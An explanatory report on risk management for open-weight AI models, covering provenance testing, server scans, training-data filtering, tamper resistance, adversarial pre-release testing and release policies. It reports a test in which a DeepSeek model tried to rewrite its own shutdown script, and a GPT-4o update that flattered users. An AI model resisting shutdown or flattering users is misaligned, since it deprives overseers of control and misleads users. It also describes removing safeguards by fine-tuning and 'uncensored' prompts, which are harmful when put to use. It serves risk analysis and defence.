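*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, and this figure covers only OpenAI's own page. Downloads of repackaged copies from other accounts count toward those accounts' totals, and copies shared by BitTorrent aren't counted at all.

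A developer can also list every variant whose uploader named its model as the parent, but naming a parent is optional and nobody checks the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026 and cites an earlier study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those models presumably had no parent because their uploaders trained them from scratch.

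People can fill some of the gaps by reading a model's documentation. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators looked for each model's parent in its model card, repository and research paper. They counted a model as derived only if it had inherited another model's weights, because unrelated models often share an architecture or code. Reading reveals the parent only if the uploader has recorded it somewhere. In June 2024, outsiders showed that Llama3-V had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. As Bin Adil and Aamir point out, such discoveries have depended on someone with the right skills deciding to investigate.

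### Comparing weights

If a suspect model's weights are public, the developer can compare them with those of its own model, but it is hard to decide how much similarity is suspicious. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before they saw it next to the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

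*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test for this question. The null hypothesis, the assumption to be tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, while someone who fine-tunes a model starts with its finished weights, so a variant is not independent of its parent. Two models trained on the same data are independent if each had its own random start.

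The test uses a symmetry in these models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are small computing elements, and their order doesn't matter. Rearranging them and moving their connections to match gives a model with exactly the same output. Since the starting weights are random and standard training treats all units alike, training was as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the developer's model as the original.

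The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing units in the same positions.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the developer's model at random and measure again. Repeat this, say, 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is.
4. Add one to that count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

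If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than a shuffled one to match the suspect, so it could rank anywhere among the 100 versions. If the suspect is a variant, its units are normally still in the parent's order, so the original is more similar to it than every shuffled copy is. The p-value is then (0 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.01. Two independent models would produce such a result only 1% of the time, which is different from a 1% chance that the models are independent.

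Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster statistic. For each unit in one model, software finds the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. It then checks whether the matched units are in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. Suppose a layer had only four units. If they matched in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every d would be zero and r would be 1. If they matched in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences would add up to 10, and r would be 1 − 60/60, or 0. Statisticians know how r varies when the matching is random, so the software can convert r directly into a p-value. It does this for each layer and combines the results.

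Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the faster tests detected all of them, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself, so even heavy further training doesn't necessarily hide a model's origin. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

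To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data in the same way, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests correctly found no relationship between the two models.

A small p-value doesn't show which model came first. Two variants of the same parent aren't independent of each other, so a developer that built its own model on someone else's could mistake a sibling for a descendant. The test gives exact p-values only when both models have the same architecture. Another version works across architectures, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were kept when Meta cut it down to make Llama 3.2 3B. In experiments, this version's results behave like p-values, but the researchers haven't proved that they are p-values.

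Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reduces the data and time needed to compare models' weights. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes and compares it with samples from 37 well-known models, which takes about two minutes. In a trial on 13 models with documented parents, the tool picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the trial was small. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%.

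The tool also recognises repackaged models. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. However, the tool can't reliably tell a heavily compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. A developer could therefore learn that a file came from its model but not whether anyone had removed the safeguards.

### Comparing answers

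Some variants are available only through a website or app, so a developer can prompt them but can't inspect their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this situation. They send the same short, random prompts to the suspected variant and its possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way.

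Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. Each extra comparison adds another chance of error, so they use stricter thresholds when there are more controls. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

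Suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 33% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The p-value for that difference is about 0.075 with 1,000 prompts, which is not significant, and about 0.006 with 3,000 prompts, which is significant. But the suspect might agree more with the possible parent only because the two learned from similar data. Using more prompts therefore helps the test find more descendants, but also makes it more likely to flag models that merely resemble each other.

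The researchers saw this trade-off when they tested two collections of models from Hugging Face. In the table, recall is the share of true descendants that the test caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| Prompts | Precision, models with 1–4 billion weights | Recall, same models | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
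| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models were more varied, and general-purpose controls are a poor baseline for a model that specialises in medicine or code.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the original. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the original answers wrongly but confidently, and on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. They then ask the suspect model each question several times, with the options in a different order, and count how often it picks the original's wrong answer. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers, because unrelated models can often reach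 the right answer independently.

They tested this on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4%. Much of the difference arose because many comparisons gave one model plain text and the other text formatted as a chat. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods detected 81.6%, against 89.8% for the new one. A test that works well in the laboratory may therefore do badly on a commercial chatbot whose operator controls the prompt format.

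*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, identifying models by the internal pattern behind their refusals. It reports high accuracy in experiments with 76 derivative models. Safety-stripped models are likely to be hard to identify this way, because their makers try to remove the refusals.

Researchers have also published ways to defeat several kinds of provenance test, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model is unrelated if its maker wanted to hide its origin.

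### Merges, family trees and distillation

A merged model combines several parent models. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, giving each parent a fixed share. The same shares apply to any sample of the weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the shares from small samples by finding the mixture of parents that best fits the merged model. For a model whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

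Even so, their tool didn't classify that model as a merge. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added random noise, so the evidence didn't reach the tool's threshold. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents that includes the right ones. When the researchers left out one model's true parent, the tool attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, search a list of candidates for all of a suspect model's ancestors. They test whether the candidate closest to the suspect is closer than chance would explain. If so, they set that candidate aside as a probable ancestor and repeat the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of trials and selected 2.1 models on average. Its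 mathematical guarantee limits how often the method misses an ancestor, but applies only as the number of prompts becomes very large. The guarantee doesn't put the same limit on wrong inclusions, although the average of 2.1 suggests that these were rare.

Neither method shows which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover that order without the weights, using the finding that a fine-tuned model fits its training examples unusually well and that its descendants keep some of that fit. If a model fits both its own examples and another model's, it is probably the descendant. The method needs the probability each model assigns to a given text, which many chatbots don't reveal. In the paper's comparison with other methods on 25 family trees, one version of the method recovered the history best.

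Distillation is harder to detect. Someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so the new model can pick up some of the original's abilities without inheriting its weights. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to any comparison of weights. An exception is a distilled model that also started from the original's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test detected one such model, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

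Comparing answers is more promising, because a distilled model learns to imitate the original model's answers. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models among their related pairs, but their overall detection rate doesn't show how well the method detects distillation.

### Why many flags would be wrong

A test that looks accurate on a few hundred models can produce many false alarms when a developer applies it to a whole hub. Suppose a hub has 2 million models, of which 3,000 descend from the developer's model. A test that catches 90% of descendants would find 2,700. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 1,997,000 models, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and about 57% of the flagged models would be descendants.

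The first row of the table shows this example. The second uses the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the third assumes a much lower rate of false alarms.

| Descendants caught | Unrelated models wrongly flagged | True descendants flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,700 | About 2,000 | 57% |
| 87.8% | 1% | About 2,630 | About 20,000 | 12% |
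| 90% | 0.001% | 2,700 | About 20 | 99% |

The precision of 90% or more reported in published studies doesn't apply to a search like this, because most of the models in those studies are true descendants. In the larger of the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of the 531 models were derived, whereas fewer than one in 600 would be in the hub example.

The studies are also too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so a test with that rate would make less than one mistake on them on average. They warn that false accusations can cause legal or reputational harm, and that nobody should rely on their score alone to attribute a model or enforce a licence.

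A developer could use an output test only to draw up a shortlist, then compare the weights of the models on it. Zhu and colleagues' method gives exact p-values, which let the developer choose a very strict threshold. With a threshold of one in a billion, the developer should expect about 0.002 false alarms from 2 million independent models. This applies only to models with the same architecture, and the developer would still have to tell descendants from siblings.

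A developer could also skip the shortlist and sample the weights of every public model. At two minutes each, checking 2 million models would take one computer about seven and a half years, or 1,000 computers less than three days. A large company could afford that, though a small laboratory or a volunteer probably couldn't.

### Scanning public servers

Provenance tests can reveal which published models are related, but not where people run them. In a study published in January 2026, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys looked for computers running Ollama, the program for using models at home. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

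SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that scans over 293 days found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly. The scans found 36% of the hosts just once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2.

The researchers could also read some system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. These were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. The researchers judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity, which is about 2% of all the models they observed. The share among all prompts could be higher or lower than 7.5%, because the researchers couldn't read the rest.

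SentinelLABS counted at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts that explicitly removed safety guardrails, and Reuters reported "hundreds" of such cases. That is about 0.1% of the total, but it is a minimum because most prompts were hidden. The figure also doesn't measure how many models were stripped of their safeguards, because someone can give an "uncensored" prompt to an ordinary model, which may still refuse, and a stripped model doesn't need one.

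A developer can learn from such a scan that people use its model family and roughly which countries they are in, but it may not be able to find out who they are. The researchers couldn't determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, and many others were on home or telecom networks. The scan shows how people set up their models but not what they asked the models to do. It misses every computer that keeps Ollama's default setting and everyone who uses a different program.

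### Learning from investigations

Of these methods, only investigators' reports can connect a model to a victim. But they cover few cases and often depend on luck, as in the DeepSeek case that Unit 42 uncovered. They may also name a model family without establishing whether anyone had altered the model, as with Vapor Panda's campaign. An investigator who recovers the weights file could test where it came from, but one who has only network records usually can't.

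### Private copies and the cost of looking for them

None of these methods can find a variant that someone runs offline on a private computer without publishing the model or its output. A developer also can't estimate the number of private variants from the public ones, because people who publish their models may differ from those who don't.

To see private use, someone would have to build monitoring into the software that runs the models or into the computer itself. Users could remove it from the software, as they can the filters that some developers supply with open models. Casper and colleagues describe disabling such add-ons as trivial for anyone who has the weights. Software monitoring would therefore mostly record users who had no reason to avoid it, including the hospitals and banks that chose open models for privacy. Hardware monitoring would be harder to avoid, but it would cover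 far more people's private work.

Even the limited methods differ in how much they intrude on people's privacy. A provenance test on a public file uses only what the uploader chose to share. Scanning for open servers can expose the instructions that people wrote for their own models, and some of those people may not know that strangers can read what they wrote. Researchers can reduce the harm by publishing totals without addresses, but a developer would need the omitted details to act against a particular user.

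## What can a developer do before it releases the weights?

A developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't do either to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Releasing the weights is therefore the last decision about an open model that the developer fully controls. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released that August.

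Before releasing the weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and test the most dangerous version that others could make. It can also delay the release or withhold the weights. Only withholding them prevents other people from getting copies, but it also gives up the benefits of openness. The other measures help the developer make the copies less dangerous or judge how dangerous they could become.

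### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first phase of training, when they process trillions of tokens of text. Researchers have found it hard to remove knowledge after that. Safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold what it knows, so a little fine-tuning can get the model to share it. If a model never learned a subject, anyone who wants its help with it has to teach the model first.

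O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used software to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on such text to try to teach them what they had missed. The models remained substantially resistant after up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing defences added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

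Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filtering was crude and removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. That loss might matter more to a developer that sells its model to biologists than it did to the researchers.

The experiment measured knowledge with questions that stand in for dangerous expertise, so it doesn't show how much filtering would hinder someone seeking practical help with a weapon. The models were also small. Larger models can learn more from each example, and nobody knows whether they would need much stricter filtering. They might work out some dangerous facts from harmless text that a filter lets through.

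A more immediate limit is that a filtered model can still use information supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues found that such a model could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer, such as one from a textbook or scientific paper. Someone running the model at home could get a similar effect by connecting it to a search engine. One technique for suppressing knowledge in a finished model did stop it from answering from a supplied passage, but fine-tuning could undo this. Filtering may still slow people down, since human experts are better than beginners at finding technical answers online, and models trained on a subject may likewise be better at it than filtered ones. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

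Results elsewhere are mixed. Filtering seems to last best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does less to control simple tendencies, such as whether a model is rude or refuses harmful requests, and it has worked poorly for very narrow scientific topics. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to look for it.

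Mistakes are also expensive. A filter has to recognise dangerous material in every language the model learns, and the developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run. The developer would then have to start again or release a model trained on dangerous material that the filter should have removed.

Hacking is particularly awkward to filter because defending software takes many of the same skills as attacking it. Moonshot has made the best-documented attempt so far.

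### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. During development, the company had noticed that two parts of the training included material about hacking. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies these parts as mid-training, a phase that follows pretraining, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

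Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version scored 90.5%. The Indian Express reported that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor and that nobody had independently verified the results.

If the scores are right, Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability without reversing it. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. In practice, failures probably cluster on the hardest flaws, where a second attempt helps less. Those may also be the flaws that matter most, but an overall score doesn't show which ones the model can no longer exploit.

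Moonshot also seems to have intervened later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same 2.8-trillion-weight base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may already have learned about hacking in pretraining, and fine-tuning might restore much of the lost skill. Both scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them, so they can't show whether it would. Outsiders could test this only with the weights, which Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November.

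Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson, who give no test scores for it. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who thinks removing material on cyberattacks from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but can't eliminate the risk. His view seems to fit Moonshot's figures too.

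### Making safeguards costly to remove

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to restore a removed ability, or remove a safeguard, once the weights are public. A developer that trains for it has two aims that often conflict, since it wants to keep the model's useful skills while making the harmful ones expensive to restore. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that give the highest value of

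U(θ) − λ · max H(A(θ))

where the maximum covers every attack A that costs no more than a budget k. U is the model's score on useful tasks. A(θ) is the model after the attack, and H is that altered model's score on harmful tasks. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight it gives to preventing harm.

Suppose a developer is comparing two defences. The first leaves the model with a useful score of 80, but the best attack within the budget raises its harmful score to 60. The second lowers the useful score to 70 and holds the harmful score to 30. Each defence's total is its useful score minus λ times its harmful score. If λ is 1, the totals are 20 and 40, so the developer should choose the second defence. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 68 and 64, so the developer should choose the first.

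A developer can't try every possible attack to find the most damaging one. Researchers therefore train the model against a few kinds of attack and hope that the protection extends to others, but it often doesn't.

Henderson and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They tried to stop others from adapting a small language model to identify people's gender from short biographies, while keeping it useful for identifying their professions. Later researchers applied similar ideas to dangerous knowledge in much larger models. The designers often reported that these defences withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

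Casper and colleagues report, however, that the best defences last only several hundred steps when someone other than the designer attacks them. Leading methods of safety training and "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which is the trade-off that λ represents.

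The gap between claims and tests may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The designers counted examples and the outside testers counted steps, and one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, which is within the range the designers claimed. The more serious problem is that a defence that holds against one kind of attack can fail against another, or against the same kind with different settings, so a designer who tests only a few attacks can honestly report a strong result that doesn't hold up against others.

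Even a defence that works as claimed may not cost an attacker much to overcome. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. By that measure, resisting 10,000 steps, as reported in *Deep Ignorance*, is an impressive scientific result but adds little to the cost of an attack. Finding good training material may be harder than paying for the computing, though nobody has established how much harder.

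It also takes only one person to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the stripped version for free once that person uploads it. Tamper resistance therefore achieves little if it stops the average user but not the most capable person willing to publish a variant.

Tamper resistance looks most promising for specialised knowledge that is hard to find in a form suitable for training, and least promising for refusals, since almost anyone can write examples of a model agreeing to a request. Some researchers have suggested teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a modified version that no longer refuses would still give useless answers. So far, this training often fails to carry over to differently worded questions, and it can change the model's answers to other questions.

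### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least test what tampering would produce. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles.

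The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

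OpenAI's study is much better evidence about an open model than a test of its refusals, which somebody can remove. OpenAI also knows more about training its models than most attackers do, so its attempt was probably stronger than anything a hobbyist could manage at the time. But the weights stay public while methods improve. Someone with better training data or tools in 2027 might get more out of the same weights, so the study gives an estimate for 2025 and can't set an upper limit for later years.

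A developer also can't test every way to alter a model. Somebody can merge it with another model, for example, or give it more time to reason about each answer. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet agree on which alterations an adequate test must include. Without a standard, a developer could choose a weak attack and report a reassuring result.

Most developers haven't reported testing their models by fine-tuning them adversarially before release. When Casper and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported doing so. Developers often don't publish results from ordinary safety tests either. An October 2026 analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, found published safety results for 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese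 AI companies. The companies may have tested other models without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check those tests.

### Comparing each model with the last one

OpenAI's study depends partly on a comparison with models that people could already download. The comparison is a way to consider marginal risk, since withholding a model protects very little if people can already download an equally capable one.

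Moonshot uses a similar standard. It says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company says K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws, but less well than other advanced models already available.

If every developer compares its model only with the last release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a test of dangerous skill runs from 0 to 100, experts expect serious harm from models that score 70, and the best open model scores 50. A developer releases a model that scores 55, reasoning that five points is a minor increase. The next developer compares its model with that one and releases a model that scores 60. Two more releases, each five points higher, bring the score to 70, though each developer could describe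 its own increase as minor.

If every developer released only models weaker than the strongest existing one, the maximum strength could never rise. But developers can't measure dangerous skills precisely enough to enforce such a rule for models near the limit, and a single company that ignores it raises the limit for everyone else. The careful companies can then release stronger models without changing their policies.

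A test score also leaves out cost and convenience. Suppose another developer built a much smaller model with the same hacking skill as Kimi K3, which TeamT5 thought was too expensive for hackers. The smaller model would score no higher, but many more people could use it. The developer would have to compare running costs as well as capabilities to notice the difference.

Fixed thresholds, like those in NTIA's plan, would help with the first problem. A developer could decide not to release any model that gives a beginner a certain amount of help with a weapon, whatever else is available. But such a limit loses much of its purpose once someone else has released a model that exceeds it. A sensible policy probably needs both kinds of test, and DeepSeek's new policy has elements of each.

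### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes people being unable to correct a model or shut it down. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will classify each model separately in each area. A model with an unremarkable overall ranking can therefore face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

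The levels, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe them, depend on how the model compares with others:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models available only through controlled access | Analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
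| L3 | At least equal to those leading models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

DeepSeek may pause a release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if too much risk remains after it has taken precautions, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A red line marks a risk that the company considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the remaining risk.

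Approval to offer hosted access to a model doesn't cover releasing its weights. Exame (2026) points out that DeepSeek could therefore offer a model on its website without ever letting anyone download it. DeepSeek hasn't said it will close any particular model, and it says it remains committed to open weights.

DeepSeek will also test models intended for open release without the filters it uses on its own service, since these don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) describes tests in which Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted service would have made the downloaded version seem much safer than it was.

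Testing the model with filters switched off shows DeepSeek how it will behave when somebody first downloads it, but not how it will behave after fine-tuning. To learn what a determined person could turn it into, the company would also need to retrain the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that is able to deceive people but isn't inclined to poses less risk than one that is both able and inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, but users can change an open model's inclinations with fine-tuning, so DeepSeek should put much more emphasis on ability when it decides whether to release the weights.

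Because the levels depend on comparisons with other models, a model can also move to a lower level without becoming safer. Suppose DeepSeek withholds an L3 model because it matches the best closed models at hacking. When those closed models improve, the withheld model falls to L2. If another company then releases a stronger open model, it falls to L1 and needs only the applicable safety assessment. This could be reasonable, since the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it might last only a few months. The strictest condition, the documented margin below the red lines, would also no longer apply just when other dangerous models had become easier to obtain.

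Much depends on the company's own judgement. Actualno reports that DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert opinion and international discussion. The ethics committee will have at least seven members, from departments including management, safety, legal affairs, products and operations, and it may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating a model must be independent of those managing its release. It also says DeepSeek will explain its reasons for publication in the model card, but hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

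Outsiders will therefore be able to check whether DeepSeek filled in a statement, but they won't easily be able to check whether it measured the margin well. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy has no track record yet. A good early test would be a model that DeepSeek ranks as L3 in one area and has a strong commercial reason to release.

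### Releasing in stages or not at all

Publishing the weights is irreversible, but developers can delay it by giving people limited access first. They might start with a small group of testers, then offer hosted access to everyone, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use the model. Moonshot did something close to this with K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its own services from 24 October while promising the weights by 4 November. That left at most 11 days, enough to notice obvious problems but not to retrain a large model or carry out a long outside evaluation.

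A developer can also let people fine-tune a hosted copy of the model and monitor what they try to train it to do. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing for an open release would normally allow harmful training at this stage to see realistic misuse, so users would have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This may be too optimistic, because anyone who is planning a serious crime and expects the weights within weeks has good reason to wait and work on a private computer. The trial would still reveal careless misuse and common mistakes.

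Early access has its own risk if testers receive the weights themselves, as the LLaMA leak showed. Several technical schemes try to avoid this by giving users only part of the model or restricting where they can run it:

| Scheme | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | Part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server | It is slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part |
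| Hardware locking | The model runs only on approved, secure chips | It needs specialised equipment that many developers and users lack |
| Homomorphic encryption | Users run an encrypted model, but need the developer to encrypt their inputs | Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights |

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because nobody outside the company can run the whole model independently. Of the three, split deployment seems closest to practical use for large language models. Attackers can already reconstruct the hidden part of a small model when that part is also small. Researchers don't know how much of a large model a company would have to hide to make reconstruction too expensive.

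A developer can use the time before release to reduce the harm a model could do. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This doesn't make the model itself safer, but someone who downloads it later can't exploit a flaw that an organisation has already fixed, even if they remove the model's safeguards.

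Alibaba went further and launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. This matters because so many variants derive from Qwen. People can still alter the older Qwen models they have, and Alibaba continues to release new ones with open weights. TechNode reported on 4 December that the company had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates that it has 35 billion weights.

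Alibaba's motives are hard to separate. Ding and Anderson link Chinese developers' recent restraint to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for cyberattacks, but a company can also earn more from its best model if customers have to pay for access. Either motive would keep the weights private for now, but a company that withheld a model for commercial reasons might release it as soon as a competitor offered something similar for free.

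Withholding the weights also disadvantages people with no harmful purpose. Hospitals and banks that can't send records to an outside company would have to use an older model, and independent researchers couldn't examine the new one. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as an open release that let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A developer could instead give some researchers private access, but it would then choose who looks for its mistakes.

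Withholding the weights is easiest to justify, despite these drawbacks, when the model is well ahead of every open alternative in a dangerous area, because attackers can't easily get the same ability elsewhere. The justification weakens as competitors catch up. If a developer expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model in three months, waiting delays attackers by three months, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time.

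## Can hosting sites stop a variant once it is out?

A model hub can delete its own copy of a variant and close the account that posted it, but it can't reach copies on other sites or on people's computers. Removal can therefore stop a variant completely only if it comes before anyone has saved the file. After that, a hub can still make the variant harder to find, which is more likely to put off curious people than those determined to get it.

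### What a hub can do

Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints. A user who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says the report opens a public discussion. Other people can check the complaint and add evidence, but the discussion also alerts the uploader, and anyone who wants the file, that it may soon be removed.

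After reviewing a report, Hugging Face can label the content, lower its ranking, remove it, ask the uploader to change it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a page by the independent terms archive ConductAtlas, reproduces this list from the site's content policy. Hugging Face's older *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also mentions asking the uploader to make a high-risk model private or control who can download it.

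| Measure | Effect on someone looking for the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" label | They see a warning | It doesn't prevent a download |
| Lower ranking | They are less likely to come across the model | A direct link still works |
| Access conditions | They have to log in and accept terms | The uploader decides who gets in |
| Removal | The link stops working | Copies elsewhere remain |
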